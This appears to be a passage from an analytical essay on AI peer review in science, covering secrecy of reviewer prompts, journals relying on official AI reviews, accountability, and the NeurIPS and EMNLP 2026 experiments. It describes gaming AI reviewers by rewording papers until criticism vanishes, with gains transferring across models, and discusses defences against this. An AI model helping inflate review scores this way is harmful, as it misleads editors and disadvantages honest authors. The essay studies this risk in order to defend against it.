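The evidence so far suggests that keeping the AI reviewer's model or instructions secret offers limited protection. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, rewrites kept more than 60% of their gain with AI reviewers that had not guided the rewriting, so an author who guessed the wrong model would still benefit. Hiding the instructions seems to protect a venue even less than hiding the model, because changing only the review form made less difference, although that comparison used very few papers.

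Publishing the prompts probably helps auditors more than it helps people gaming the scores, because auditors can't reproduce a score or repeat the venue's test without the exact model and instructions. The case for naming the model before the deadline is weaker, since knowing it seems to make a real difference to authors.

A venue could withhold some details of its setup until after the decisions. Before the deadline, it would publish a digital fingerprint of the full setup, a short code that changes if anyone edits the files. After the decisions, it would release the files so that anyone could check them against the fingerprint. Authors would learn the details too late to use them that year, and auditors could work under a confidentiality agreement in the meantime. Whatever the venue publishes, its own test should assume that authors know everything, so that passing doesn't depend on secrecy.

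### Journals without routine human reviews

King and Worthington's study found AI comments better than those of well-paid experts. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) quotes one of the responses they discuss, in which journals would publish an official AI prompt. Authors would submit the resulting AI review with their paper, along with a letter about open questions and any points where they disagree with the review.

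The option they call most realistic goes further, with some journals no longer using human reviews routinely, according to Times Higher Education. The editor would judge the paper, the official AI review and the author's response. The editor could also run a new AI review with private prompts, and would ask for a human review only if necessary. King imagines a review process that takes a week and a half.

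Running the official prompt before submission could improve papers. Turner describes how Paul Bloom, who edits *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, had Claude review a paper he had already submitted elsewhere. Claude's review recommended rejecting the paper and running two more studies, and Bloom wished he had gotten the review before submitting.

But an author can also use the official prompt to reframe the paper until the criticism disappears, which is how adversarial repackaging works. The AI review that reaches the editor may then be the most favourable of many. The private review is a good precaution, but score gains transfer between AI reviewers, so it would probably catch only part of the inflation. Musgrave reports that King and Worthington also urge authors to submit a log of their exchanges with the AI, but that their own paper came without one. With a log, an editor could see which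 criticisms had disappeared and check whether the author had answered them with new evidence or only new wording.

King and Worthington's results provide little support for using AI in decisions because, as Turner points out, they concern only the part of reviewing that helps authors improve a paper. Musgrave objects that the judges saw the reviews without the papers, so they may have rewarded form over substance. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that, in a later check, the AI judge was given the full manuscript and still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs. This largely answers Musgrave's objection for the AI judge, but not for the three former editors.

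King and Worthington warn that AI reviews could push science towards conventional arguments and conclusions. Musgrave describes a related worry, that an official prompt would lock in whatever standards were dominant when it was written. Journals could revise their prompts, and human reviewers have orthodoxies too. But an author whose work offends one human reviewer may find a more sympathetic one, while an official prompt applies the same standard to every submission.

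### Who answers for a wrong decision?

Baumann and colleagues say that their two conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Even a system that nobody could game, and that kept the full variety of opinion, would leave open who is responsible when a review is wrong. They also see peer review as a way for a scientific community to steer its own research, and consider full delegation to AI a "risky transfer of powers". King, despite his results, asks whether OpenAI and Anthropic should decide what counts as good science. Verma warns that the values a model learns from human annotators during training may not be those of peer review.

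Conferences already hold authors responsible for text that an AI wrote. A matching rule would require venues to name a person who answers for each decision and has the authority and time to overrule the AI score. UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire* proposes something similar for journals. Authors would have a right to respond to AI reviews, journals would limit those reviews to tasks they can validate, and human reviewers would remain responsible for final judgements.

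Human reviewers are usually anonymous, so they don't answer publicly for bad reviews, but an area chair can question them or stop inviting those who do poor work. A reviewer's mistake affects only a few papers, while a fault in a venue's AI system could affect every submission. The case for holding someone accountable for a system therefore gets stronger as it scores a larger share of papers.

Baumann and colleagues argue that future improvement doesn't justify using systems that fail today, although some people expect better models to make these concerns obsolete. They add that questions of accountability would remain even if gaming stopped working. A venue doesn't have to predict how fast models will improve. It can consider using a better model once that model passes the test by resisting rewriting and detecting damaged science.

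Other parts of Baumann and colleagues' research programme address the questions that a pass mark can't answer:

- Surveys of what authors, reviewers, organisers and the public value in peer review. In one survey they cite, 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews.
- User studies of whether reviewers catch AI errors or repeat them, and of which interfaces keep people thinking critically.
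- Better incentives for human reviewers, who get little credit for careful work.

In King and Worthington's study, RapidPeer's experts knew that good work would probably bring them more paid reviews, yet the AI reviews still won most comparisons. This suggests that better incentives may improve human comments without making them better than AI ones. Such incentives could still be worthwhile for judgements of significance, which AI reviewers handle worst.

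### The experiments at NeurIPS and EMNLP

Two conferences designed experiments for 2026 that address some of these questions. Neither appears to have published results yet.

NeurIPS (2026) built a language model into its reviewing platform and randomly assigned participating reviewers to one of three conditions for each paper: no AI, a model with minimal guidance, or a model with more structured guidance. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. The organisers log all exchanges between reviewer and model, with random codes in place of names. Reviewers and the papers' authors had to consent.

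Because conditions are assigned separately for each paper, the same reviewer can work under different conditions, which helps distinguish the effect of AI from a reviewer's general harshness. Researchers could also use the logs to measure how often reviewers adopt the model's suggestions unchanged. But some reviewers assigned to work without AI may have used their own chatbots. In Kim and colleagues' survey, some ICML reviewers admitted doing so despite a complete ban. That would make the conditions more alike and hide part of any difference between them.

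EMNLP shows AI reviews only to authors, after they have responded to their human reviews, so the AI reviews play no role in decisions. Authors can then fill in an anonymous survey about the AI reviews' accuracy and relevance. University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026) aims to compare the usefulness and factual accuracy of reviews from AI tools, and says the findings should help EMNLP, AAAI and other conferences. Authors can readily notice when a review misdescribes their paper, but they are less impartial about whether a criticism is fair.

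Neither design includes rewritten papers, so even very favourable results would not show whether the scores can be gamed. NeurIPS could test this with a small change in a later year. With the authors' consent, it could randomly give some AI-assisted reviewers a presentation-only rewrite instead of the original. It could then compare the AI-assisted ratings of both versions with ratings from reviewers who read the same versions without AI.
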